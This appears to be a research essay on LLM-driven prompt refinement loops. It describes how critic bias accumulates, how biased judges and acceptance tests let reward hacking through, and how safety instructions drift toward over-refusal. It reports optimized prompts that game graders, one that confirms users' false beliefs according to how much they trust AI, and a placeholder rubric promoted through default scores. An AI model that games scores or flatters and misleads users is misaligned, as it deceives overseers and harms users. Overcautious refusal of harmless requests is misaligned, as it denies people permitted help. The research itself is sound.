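### If every comment pushed equally hard

Suppose a number could describe how far each criticism pushes the instruction in one direction, such as towards longer answers. In round $t$ the push is

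$$c_t = g_t + b + e_t$$

where $g_t$ is what the task calls for, $b$ is the critic's constant bias and $e_t$ is a random error of typical size $s$. If the edits simply add up, then after $T$ rounds the bias contributes $Tb$ and the random errors, as in a long chain of calls, only about $s\sqrt{T}$. The two contributions are equal when

$$Tb = s\sqrt{T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \left(\frac{s}{b}\right)^2$$

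With $b = 0.2$ and $s = 1$, the random error in a single comment is typically five times as large as the bias, so someone who read only a few comments would hardly notice the bias. After 25 rounds, the bias and the random errors have each contributed about 5. After 100 rounds, the bias has contributed 20 and the random errors about 10.

Text doesn't really add up this way. A second "Be concise" doesn't make the answers twice as concise, and opposite requests don't cancel. The rewriter can also delete an earlier addition, whereas the sum keeps every term. The critic also comments on the current outputs, so one biased toward long answers will probably stop asking for length once the answers are long enough. The bias's effect should therefore weaken as the instruction gets closer to what the critic favors. The model is still right that a bias too small to see in one comment can matter after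 many.

### Rules that enter and leave

An instruction consists largely of separate rules, so a better question is whether a given rule is in the text. Take the advice "Double-check your answer". If the instruction lacks it, the rewriter adds it in any given round with probability $a$. If the instruction contains it, the rewriter removes it with probability $d$. The probability $p_t$ that the rule is present after round $t$ then follows

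$$p_{t+1} = (1-d)\,p_t + a\,(1-p_t)$$

Over many rounds, additions and removals balance, and the probability settles at

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

Starting from an instruction without the rule, the probability after $T$ rounds is

$$p_T = \frac{a}{a+d}\left[1-(1-a-d)^T\right]$$

With $a = 0.15$ and $d = 0.03$, the probability is about 72% after ten rounds and 83% in the long run. When the rule is missing, the rewriter adds it in only about one round in seven, but once added, it stays for 33 rounds on average.

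In this model, critic bias means a high $a$ for one rule. If the rewriter deletes that rule, the critic's feedback soon includes it again. A random remark rarely comes up twice, so deleting it once is usually enough. The table shows the probability that each kind of advice is in the text.

| Kind of advice | $a$ | $d$ | After 1 round | After 10 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
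| Stock advice | 0.15 | 0.03 | 15% | 72% | 83% | 83% |
| Rarer habit that the rewriter almost never deletes | 0.03 | 0.005 | 3% | 26% | 71% | 86% |
| Remark that rarely recurs | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.5% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| Advice that the critic gives almost immediately | 0.9 | 0.03 | 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The rarer habit eventually appears in more instructions than the stock advice, but a ten-round experiment would make it look fairly harmless. The long-run figure depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $d$. For the stock advice, it would fall from 83% to 71% if the critic gave the advice half as often or if the rewriter deleted it twice as often.

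Ma and colleagues found that their critic repeated itself between steps, which suggests that $a$ can stay high throughout a run. The model is too simple because it treats rules as independent. Work on agentic context engineering describes how a rewriter can lose many rules at once when it rewrites the whole text.

### What keeps a rule in the text

Rules tend to stay partly because every round starts from the current text. In the loop that Melcer and colleagues used, the critic is asked for advice on the current instruction and the rewriter is asked for a new version of it, but neither is asked whether anything should be removed. Some rewriters also see older versions, as with TextGrad's imitation of momentum, and they may treat a rule that appears in three versions in a row as worth keeping.

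The errors also provide little evidence against a rule once it is in the instructions. If a rule fixes a fault, that fault no longer appears among the errors. This is harmless when the rule is useful, but the errors don't expose useless rules either. "Double-check your answer" causes no errors in the message-sorting example, so no batch of errors would give a critic grounds to remove it. A harmful rule does cause errors, but the critic still has to trace them to the rule. An acceptance test that requires a higher score makes useless rules harder to remove, because deleting one leaves the score about the same.

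The Web of Lies instruction with the false rule about definitive answers shows how such text can persist. Melcer and colleagues print the version in which the rule first appeared and the version from two iterations later. The later version keeps all seven numbered sections in the same order, and several of the headings are more forceful.

| First version with the rule | Two iterations later |
|---|---|
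| "Develop a systematic approach" | "Develop a systematic and exhaustive approach" |
| "Be extremely persistent and thorough" | "Be EXTREMELY persistent and thorough", with a warning against "unknown" |
| "Show your complete reasoning process" | "Show your complete reasoning process with no gaps" |
| "Implement verification and cross-checking" | "Implement rigorous verification and cross-checking" |

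In this run, the rewriter dropped some specific techniques while adding emphasis to general ones. One of the dropped techniques was a sensible tip to split a puzzle into unconnected parts and solve each separately. A model that treats each rule as either present or absent doesn't capture the change in emphasis, though this is evidence from only one run.

### Why chains of learners drift towards their expectations

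Cognitive scientists study a similar process called iterated learning. A learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and produces new data for the next learner. Researchers first used the idea to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the one before.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

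$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $d$ is the data. The prior $P(h)$ is how probable the learner considers the hypothesis before seeing any data, and the posterior $P(h \mid d)$ is its probability afterwards.

If each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, the chain converges to the prior. After enough learners, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

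The main step of the proof is short. If the previous learner's hypothesis already follows the prior, the data $d$ appear with probability $P(d)$, and the next learner chooses $h$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

because $P(d \mid h)$ sums to 1 over all possible data. So the prior reproduces itself. A standard theorem about Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one, adds that the chain reaches this distribution from any starting point, as long as it can't get stuck in one hypothesis or in a fixed cycle. Griffiths and Kalish explain the result intuitively. The first data are only one piece of information, while the prior influences every learner in turn.

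With two competing hypotheses, the long-run probability of either one has the form $a/(a+d)$, where $a$ is the chance that the next learner switches to that hypothesis and $d$ is the chance that the next learner switches away from it.

In an invented example, better data slow the drift toward a learner's prior but don't change where it ends. Each learner decides whether a document recommends double-checking, using a one-word report that is wrong 10% of the time. The learner expects 80% of documents to recommend it, and its decision determines what the next document recommends. A document that doesn't recommend double-checking is followed by one that does with probability 0.37, and the reverse happens with probability 0.09. The long-run share of documents that recommend it is therefore 80%, the same as the prior. If the report is wrong only 1% of the time, the probabilities fall to 0.048 and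 0.012, and the long-run share is still 80%. The gap between the current share and the prior then halves about every 11 rounds instead of about every round.

The result changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. If the report is wrong 10% of the time, the learner always believes it. Errors are then equally likely in both directions, so the share of documents that recommend double-checking settles at 50%. If the report is wrong 25% of the time, the learner's 80% expectation outweighs any report, so every document recommends double-checking.

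Griffiths and Kalish found a similar exaggeration when they simulated 260 artificial languages. Their learners' prior gave half the probability to 4 languages with systematic rules and half to 256 languages with arbitrary words. When learners picked the most probable language after seeing only one example, the arbitrary languages disappeared.

*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that weak learning biases may be enough to produce features found in nearly all languages. If the same holds for refined instructions, a piece of advice could appear in almost all of them even if the critic only weakly prefers it.

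Using different models as critic and rewriter may not average out their preferences either. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reports earlier work that mixed learners with different biases in one chain. The variants that emerged, though indirectly, were those that learners with stronger biases favoured.

### How well the theory fits a refinement loop

The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and learn in the same way. That is roughly true when one language model fills every role. It also assumes that each learner gets data only from the previous learner and knows how that data was generated.

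A refinement loop usually breaks the assumption about the source of the data, because the critic receives new outputs in each round and often reference labels too. If the outside world also shapes the data, a chain ends up reflecting both the world and the prior. An instruction refined on good evidence should therefore settle somewhere between the task's requirements and the models' priors. The small effect of false labels in the experiments by Melcer and colleagues suggests that on some tasks it may settle close to the priors.

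Refinement loops also pass on far more than a sample of data. A rewriter that copies most of the old text preserves it almost perfectly, which corresponds to small values of $a$ and $d$, so the drift could take longer than most loops run.

Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, show that making each training session slightly longer than the last can stop a chain of learners from losing what it started with. A rewriting loop could imitate this by showing the critic more cases in later rounds. But pooling many cases tends to produce vaguer advice, so the loop would have to keep the criticisms separate.

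### Chains of language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested the theory on GPT-4. In one experiment, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. The program then drew a random age between 1 and that prediction, and asked again using the new age. Each task had 100 chains of 12 rounds.

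By their estimate, the chains took from 1 round, for coin flips, to 11 rounds, for film earnings, to settle. These figures are rough. In the coin task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten flips and estimated how often the coin would land heads. Its estimates gradually moved towards 0 and 1, but the statistical test still put convergence at the first round. The test mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another, so it could easily miss a spread in both directions.

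Zhu and Griffiths also assume that a language model treats the text in its prompt roughly as Bayes' rule requires and samples its answer. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains* (2025) examines whether models sample or decide deterministically. If they decide deterministically, the end of the chain may differ from the prior, as in the double-checking example.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied longer texts without assuming that models have priors. A model rewrote a text written by a person and passed the result to a new copy of itself, 50 times in a row. The study used six models and three tasks: rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, taking inspiration from it, and continuing it.

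They fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as its length, from the same property of the original:

$$x_{\text{final}} = I + m\,x_{\text{initial}}, \qquad x^* = \frac{I}{1-m}$$

If the slope $m$ is between 0 and 1, repeated chains approach $x^*$, which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. A smaller $m$ means a stronger pull. If $I$ is 200 words and $m$ is 0.6, the attractor is 500 words, so one chain would lengthen a 100-word text to 260 words and shorten a 1,000-word text to 800. The pull weakens as the text nears the attractor, unlike the constant push in the additive model.

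The pull was strongest when the model continued the text and weakest when it rephrased the text. Refinement requests probably differ in a similar way. "Improve this instruction" gives the rewriter much more freedom than "change only the sentence about deadlines", so the model's preferences should enter the instruction faster.

Whether texts became shorter or longer also depended on the model. On average, they shrank with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B and grew with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B. A critic's effect on length may therefore differ between models.

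The effect of one rewrite was sometimes a poor predictor of the effect of many. Reading difficulty hardly changed after one step but changed greatly over a whole chain. On the inspiration task, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

These experiments concern outputs, and no score or reference label constrained the texts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that even telling models to pass a message on "as accurately as possible" may artificially stabilise its meaning, and it compares chains with and without that request.

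The need to communicate could also limit the drift. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) reports an argument that the need to be expressive may stop a chain of models from collapsing into a few uninformative sentences. In a refinement loop, the need to perform the task could similarly limit drift, at least in rules that affect the score.

Biases don't have to grow steadily. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training amplifies prior biases at every step if models learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way. But in its own experiments, which trained models on text from earlier models, some features of the language rose and fell. This process changes the model itself, so it is only loosely comparable to rewriting an instruction.

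### Ten rounds of self-refinement

An older study measured growing bias directly, again in outputs. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had each of six models answer a question, criticise its own answer and revise it, for up to ten rounds. They define self-bias as the average gap between the model's score for its own work and the true score:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i] - \theta_i\right)$$

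where $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]$ is the score the model can be expected to give answer $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its true quality, ideally from a human rater. A positive value means that the model overrates its work.

The average can be zero even when the gaps are lopsided, with a few large ones on one side and many small ones on the other. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measure, distance skewness. It checks whether the gaps are spread evenly around zero:

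$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{A}{B}$$

If $x_i$ is the gap for answer $i$, then $A$ is the sum $\sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|$ and $B$ is the sum $\sum_{i,j}|x_i + x_j|$. Gaps of −8 and +8 balance, so their skewness is 0. Two gaps of +8 have a skewness of 1, the maximum.

Translation scores ranged from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. One graduate student checked 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from before the first revision and after the tenth.

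| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Bias | Distance skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 | 0.452 → 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 | 0.803 → 0.885 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 | 0.455 → 0.766 |

(Gemini's two starting scores imply a bias of about 8.4, not the 9.62 in the paper.)

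GPT-4's translations were no better after ten rounds of rewriting, but GPT-4 now rated them nearly perfect. Its bias could hardly grow further because the highest possible score is 0.

In one case, the original sentence was about four-month-old mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 wrote about four rats "without diabetes" that had developed it. Its two revisions changed "without diabetes" to "healthy" and then to "non-diabetic", but kept the contradiction. The human score stayed at about −11, while the score GPT-4 gave rose from −11 to 0.

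The loop kept a revision only if the model's own score improved, so selection by a biased score contributed to the growth. In another experiment, the models wrote up to 32 translations and picked the one they rated highest, without revising any. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32. Even an unbiased judge with random errors would somewhat overrate the answers it picks, because an answer is more likely to get the top score when the error is in its favour.

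Self-refinement did make translations more fluent, according to an automatic measure. It also raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round on a task that required about 30 given words in one text, although the model's own estimate rose faster. Bias levelled off after the fifth round in LLaMA2-70B but kept growing in the two smaller LLaMA2 models. When a separate model with access to a correct translation supplied the feedback, bias fell and the translations improved.

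All of these models are old. In Zhou's 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B, the pass rate similarly rose while accuracy stayed flat, but that experiment trained the model on a judge's verdicts. Both studies show that a model's approval of its own work can grow even when the work doesn't improve, and a critic that becomes satisfied too early would stop reporting real faults. Neither study shows that an instruction gets more biased with each rewrite.

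### When the bias arrives in the first rewrite

The best evidence against a slow build-up of bias comes from 100-step runs by Melcer and colleagues, in which the loop went through its training questions ten times instead of once, with five runs for each dataset. Accuracy on the training questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. A neural network trained this long on so few examples would normally keep improving on them while its results on new questions stalled or fell.

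Earlier work with older models found improvement over many steps. Melcer and colleagues suggest that older models may have changed an instruction bit by bit, whereas modern ones write "a fairly complex prompt on the first step". For example, Darshan and Divekar's detailed rating instruction was written in a single step.

If a first rewrite contains most of what the models consider good advice, it probably contains most of their biases too. The last row of the advice table above shows this case, where the rule has a 90% chance of being present after one round and later rounds add little to that chance.

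However, the 100-step runs measured accuracy, and an instruction can change a great deal without affecting accuracy. It could become longer, more cautious or more repetitive over 90 further steps while the task model still answered as many questions correctly. Melcer and colleagues also suspect that harmful edits may have held accuracy back in these runs, which would mean the text was still changing while accuracy stayed flat.

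Both patterns can occur in the same run. The Web of Lies instruction already had its seven sections when the rule about definitive answers first appeared, and the next two iterations mostly made the wording stronger. Fewer rounds might have prevented that escalation but wouldn't have kept out the false rule. Restarting from the original instruction wouldn't reliably remove a bias that arrives in the first rewrite either, because the same critic would probably add it again.

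## What happens when the critic's preferences also decide which edits are kept

A biased critic will keep proposing the edits it favours, so the acceptance test largely determines how many of them stay in the instruction. The test may check answers against reference labels, or it may use a judge to assess the outputs or the edit itself. Either kind of test removes the critic's bias only if its errors differ from the critic's. A judge that runs on the same model as the critic may share its bias and accept the same edits.

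### How the test changes the mix of edits

Suppose 40% of the proposed edits are cosmetic, such as tidier headings, and 60% are substantive, meaning they change how the task model handles some kind of case. A judge that shares the critic's preferences accepts 90% of the cosmetic edits and 50% of the substantive ones. An independent test accepts 10% of the cosmetic edits and 50% of the substantive ones. The table shows the results for 100 proposed edits.

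| Acceptance test | Cosmetic edits kept | Substantive edits kept | Cosmetic share of kept edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Judge with the critic's taste | 36 | 30 | 55% |
| Independent test | 4 | 30 | 12% |

Both tests keep the same 30 substantive edits, but the biased judge leaves a larger cosmetic share than no test at all. If $q$ is the cosmetic share of the proposals, and $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the acceptance rates for cosmetic and substantive edits, then

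$$\frac{\text{cosmetic edits kept}}{\text{substantive edits kept}} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{r_c}{r_s}$$

The test strengthens the critic's bias whenever $r_c$ exceeds $r_s$. If the two rates are equal, the test slows the loop without changing the mix.

Independence alone doesn't guarantee the 10% in the example. A cosmetic edit leaves accuracy about the same, so whether it passes depends on how the test treats ties. Wahi's loop keeps an edit if the pass rate doesn't fall, which would let most cosmetic edits through even with perfect labels. A rule that requires a higher score rejects ties, but some useless edits will still pass because the task model's answers vary between runs.

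A judge that reads an edit without seeing its effects has even less evidence to use. In Wahi's system, a language model from the same family as the critic reviews each edit before the program applies and tests it. Over about fifty rounds, six edits that this reviewer had approved lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the program reversed them. When the reviewer rejects an edit, the rewriter sees the earlier objections and can revise it up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that a version accepted on the third attempt may be better only at satisfying the reviewer.

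### The proxy gap

In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), the proxy gap is the measured score minus real performance. For an instruction $P$ with measured score $\hat J(P)$ and real performance $J(P)$,

$$g(P) = \hat J(P) - J(P)$$

An acceptance test compares two instructions, so its decision depends on how the gap changes:

$$\hat J(P_{\text{new}}) - \hat J(P) = \big[J(P_{\text{new}}) - J(P)\big] + \big[g(P_{\text{new}}) - g(P)\big]$$

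If a judge adds 10 points to every score, the second bracket is zero and the loop makes the same choices as it would with error-free scores. An error that favours certain edits can reverse a choice, as in this invented example.

| Instruction | Real performance | Judge that adds 10 points to everything | Judge that adds 6 points for headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| With a useful rule about deadlines | 74 | 84 | 74 |
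| With new headings only | 70 | 80 | 76 |

The judge in the last column is more accurate on average, but it picks the wrong edit. A judge's average error is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to use in an acceptance test.

A constant error matters if the loop stops at a fixed threshold, because a lenient judge could end it too early. Wahi also warns that the gap depends on the units of the score, so gaps from unrelated tests aren't comparable. He suggests reporting how the gap has changed since the start, along with the measured score and real performance. Researchers have to estimate real performance from expert ratings or separate tests, which also have errors.

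### An instruction written in the judge's vocabulary

Wahi's first paper has the clearest example involving instructions. A judge compared the task model's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The rewriter changed the instruction so that the task model began every explanation with a fixed introduction full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the task model became no more precise at identifying defects.

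Wahi writes that nothing in the edit history had pointed the rewriter to this weakness. But the critic in his system receives the failed cases and the judge's verdicts. If the judge failed a correct explanation for lacking a standard phrase, as in the revenue-target case, that verdict would be enough to suggest the edit. The rewriter could have produced the fixed introduction by following the criticism, without looking for a loophole.

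The result comes from a single run, and Wahi reports neither precision nor the number of cases behind the two percentages. His compliance suites, where a judge graded explanations in this way, had 9 to 19 cases each, and no single number of cases in that range gives both 23.1% and 80.0%. The first could be 3 of 13 and the second 12 of 15, for example, so part of the rise may come from a change in which cases were counted.

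There was also no control instruction with an equally long introduction in different words, which would have shown whether the vocabulary caused the rise. Human graders who didn't know which version they were reading could also have checked the explanations. The judge was scoring explanations, which could have become clearer even if the task model found no more defects.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) provides more controlled evidence that a flawed score can shape an instruction. Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA in three settings with deliberately exploitable scores. In one, the task model built chains of words and then criticised its own work. The language model that graded each chain also read this criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score. In another, the score rewarded agreement with the false beliefs of users who had a history of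 trusting AI advice.

In the second setting, GEPA produced an instruction for the task model to look up how the user normally treats advice, then debunk the belief if the user checks facts and confirm it if the user follows advice blindly. Across the three settings, most of the instructions that led to frequent exploitation described the strategy openly. Removing those passages generally reduced the exploitation, which is good evidence that they caused it.

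Because the researchers deliberately built the flaws into the scores, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary scores have similar flaws. They also warn that an exploit the task model already uses may not appear in the instruction. Before any refinement, the model in an early version of the word-chain task often left out the self-criticism, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to omit it.

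### The rubric that won with default scores

An acceptance test can also fail when neither the critic nor a judge is biased. In an early prototype of Wahi's code-assessment system, the instruction being refined was a rubric for rating code from 1 to 5. The test measured the average error of the resulting ratings against reference ratings, so a lower score was better.

The rewriter replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The model that was supposed to rate the code then returned prose, and the program that extracted the ratings found none. The program filled in a 3 for every quality instead of stopping. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder as the best version.

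A constant rating of 3 can have a lower average error than a model's actual ratings because it is never more than 2 points off. If the reference ratings are 2, 3, 3 and 4 and a generous model gives 4, 4, 4 and 5, the model's average error is 1.25, while four 3s have an average error of 0.5. The original rubric was evidently poor if a constant could beat it, but the constant was useless for telling good code from bad. It would have earned no credit on a test of whether the ratings put the code in the right order.

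Wahi lists this incident among the 13 rejections and reversals made by his automatic checks, but he also writes that the automatic selection promoted the rubric and only a human audit caught the mistake.

The opposite failure also occurred. One rewrite changed the required output from a single data object to a list of findings. The task model used the new format and classified the cases correctly, but the scoring program crashed on it. The run either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0%, depending on how the program handled the crash, and the sound edit was lost.

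### What extra candidates add

In Melcer and colleagues' follow-up on Web of Lies, the acceptance test helped mainly by giving the loop more attempts and less by rejecting bad edits. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of candidates per batch, but the association was weak (rank correlation 0.246, p = 0.0025).

They chose this setting because an acceptance test had already helped there. In their 24 earlier comparisons, which used direct feedback or none, runs with a test were never significantly better than runs without one, but each comparison had only an 18% chance of detecting a large effect. Rejecting bad edits may also matter more in longer runs, such as the 100-step runs described earlier.

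The follow-up scored candidates against correct labels. When the score is biased, each extra candidate is another chance to find an instruction whose score is too high. Wahi illustrates this with five invented outputs, each with a fixed probability, a real value and a measured score between 0 and 1. A program draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest measured score. In one version, two rare, low-quality outputs score too high. In the other, the most common output, which is worthless, scores too high. The table gives the average result for different numbers of draws, calculated from his figures.

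| Draws | Rare outputs overrated: measured | Rare outputs overrated: real | Common output overrated: measured | Common output overrated: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

If overrated outputs are rare, a few extra draws more than double the real value before further draws do harm, but if they are common, even the second draw does harm. A critic and a judge with the same taste are closer to the second case, because the critic keeps proposing the edits that the judge overrates. A real loop would probably do less damage than the last column suggests, since a cosmetic edit is rarely completely worthless.

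Measurements on trained models show a similar pattern. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the scores of a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) and the true reward grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. That result concerns outputs, and nobody has measured how this gap grows for instructions.

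Even an unbiased score becomes less reliable when a loop reuses a few cases to choose between versions. Wahi's team tuned a code-rating rubric on 15 software directories until its ratings matched the reference ratings on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the ratings matched on 51.9%. If the 15 directories belong to the 54, the ratings matched on about 41% of the other 39. Differences in the reference ratings may explain part of this drop, because experts supplied them for 15 of the directories and another model supplied the rest.

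### From self-refined essays to instructions

In an early experiment on this problem, described in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays. The same model acted as the judge, commenting on and scoring each essay using a rubric, and as the author, revising it five times. The researchers varied how many earlier rounds each role could see, which gave 92 series of essays per model. They also hired 23 people to rate the essays with the same rubric, three per essay.

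With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose far above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Scores from a separate copy of the judge, which was shown only one essay at a time, stayed close to the human ratings. The gap was clear when the judge and author were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when the numbers differed. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Of the rubric's four qualities, only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human raters.

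The separate copy's result suggests running the acceptance test in a fresh conversation, but that copy had no influence on the essays. If its scores had decided which revisions to keep, the loop would have selected for the copy's mistakes too.

Zhou's experiment with mathematics answers gives reason to doubt that a fresh conversation is enough. After training on one judge's verdicts, wrong answers were also more likely to be accepted by judges that had played no part in the training. A control run suggests that the verdicts were responsible. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the reference, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The problem also appeared without training, in code and competition mathematics, when a program picked the answer the judge rated highest.

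In Zhou's results, three judges from different model families all accepted the same 581 wrong answers after training. If their errors had been unrelated, the expected number would have been about 497. Shared errors made the panel worse, but the main problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own. An acceptance test therefore needs to be accurate as well as independent.

GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment, and Pan and colleagues suggested that stronger models might be less susceptible. Later evidence doesn't support relying on that suggestion. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, Rogero (2026) concludes that more capable models exploit scores in more sophisticated ways. Both findings can be true, because a model may inflate its own essay scores less and still be better at finding loopholes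 elsewhere.

The problem also occurs when the score doesn't come from a language-model judge. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeatedly improve code. The measured score rose without a gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs on graphics-processor programs and 46.8% of runs on algorithm problems.

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) refined 148 requests with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length, and counted the prompts that gamed the evaluation criteria instead of meeting them. A separate judge, GPT-4.1, flagged 85.8% of the prompts refined with TextGrad and 37.2% of those refined with their own method, PrefPO. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so some of the flags may be false alarms.

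PrefPO did better even though it gives the critic a direct role in selection. One model compares two outputs, chooses the better one and criticises the other, and the rewriter then edits the prompt that produced the losing output. So a method can give both jobs to one model without producing more gaming than TextGrad. But the methods differ in other ways, and automatic checks of the requirements chose the final prompt in both. Each prompt was also written for a single request, so the count may not carry over to instructions that apply to many inputs.

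In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), Llama 3.3 both guided the refinement and scored the results, so it could have favoured instructions that suited its taste. To check, the researchers took ten instructions from their method and ten from a competing one, and had judges from other model families score the same saved outputs against reference answers. Llama 3.3 had given their method an average of 4.68 and the competing one 4.50, and every other judge also scored their method higher.

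The lead therefore wasn't just a result of Llama's own preferences. But the comparison measures only one method's advantage over another, so it wouldn't show any inflation that affected both equally.

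## Refining safety instructions with an AI critic

A safety instruction specifies which requests a model should refuse and how it should handle the rest. It may be a system prompt, a moderation policy or a constitution (a list of principles for the model to follow). Developers often look for gaps in the instruction through adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful answers. A critic can then read the transcripts and propose changes.

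The instruction can fail in two ways. Harmful compliance means answering a request that the model should have refused, and over-refusal means refusing a harmless one. Adversarial tests are designed to find harmful compliance, so a critic that reads only the failures these tests find has no evidence of over-refusal and will always recommend a stricter instruction.

### When every failure is a harmful answer

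Suppose a pharmacy runs an online assistant, and a tester persuades it to explain how to buy more sleeping tablets than the limit allows. The critic could propose either of these rules:

> - Refuse to help anyone get around purchase limits.
> - Refuse any question that involves a large quantity of medicine.

Both rules would stop the tester. The second would also turn away a parent whose child has just swallowed a handful of vitamin tablets, but the transcripts contain no parents, so the critic can't tell from them which rule is better.

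In the model of rules that enter and leave an instruction, this evidence sets the removal probability $d$ to zero, because nothing in it counts against a strict rule. The probability that the rule is present after $T$ rounds is then

$$p_T = 1-(1-a)^T$$

With $a = 0.15$, this is about 80% after ten rounds. The rewriter never removes the rule, so it eventually appears in every instruction.

If the critic also reads conversations in which the assistant refused harmless requests, it has evidence against the broad rule. The table shows the effect on that rule, with $a$ still at 0.15.

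| Chance of removal per round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (critic sees only harmful answers) | 80% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.15 | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The narrow rule about purchase limits causes few wrong refusals, so it stays close to the top row whatever the critic reads. The loop can therefore separate the two rules using the extra evidence. In practice, the rewriter might narrow the broad rule instead of deleting it.

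The pressure to tighten the instruction may also last longer than in ordinary tasks, because adversarial testers keep inventing new attacks. A critic of arithmetic answers, by contrast, has nothing left to report once the instruction has fixed the errors. An acceptance test that counts only harmful answers does not prevent the instruction from becoming too strict, because an instruction to refuse everything would pass.

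### How a safety prompt affects both errors

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives a rough idea of the drawbacks of a single safety edit. It tested a system prompt instructing the model to consider the potential harm of combined information before responding. The researchers supplied this prompt themselves, without a critic.

| Model | Safe responses to attacks | Refusals of harmless but sensitive requests |
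|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |

A critic that saw only the attacks would have judged the prompt a clear success with both models.

Such a prompt might change how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, which signal detection theory calls discriminability, and how readily it refuses, which the theory calls the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that the type and clarity of the prompt affected the criterion more strongly and consistently than discriminability. If the same applies to a critic's edits, many of them would reduce either wrongful refusals or harmful compliance while increasing the other, without making the model better at telling the requests apart.

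Comparisons between models can hide this trade-off. Across the 21 models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Models differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a cautious model may do this poorly. A developer therefore can't infer one rate from the other and has to measure both.

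Training on one-sided examples has a similar effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful requests paired with refusals also rejected more than 20% of requests that only seemed harmful. Training changes the model's weights, so this is only an analogy for editing an instruction.

### Ten rewrites of a safety principle

*MetaSC* (Gallego, 2025) shows how the wording of a safety principle can change from one rewrite to the next. The task model answers a request, criticises its answer according to a short principle and revises it. GPT-4o-mini then reads the exchange and rewrites the principle for the next request. The table shows how the part of the principle about bad conduct changed in a run with the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 3 model.

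| Rewrites | Wording |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Safety and harmless." |
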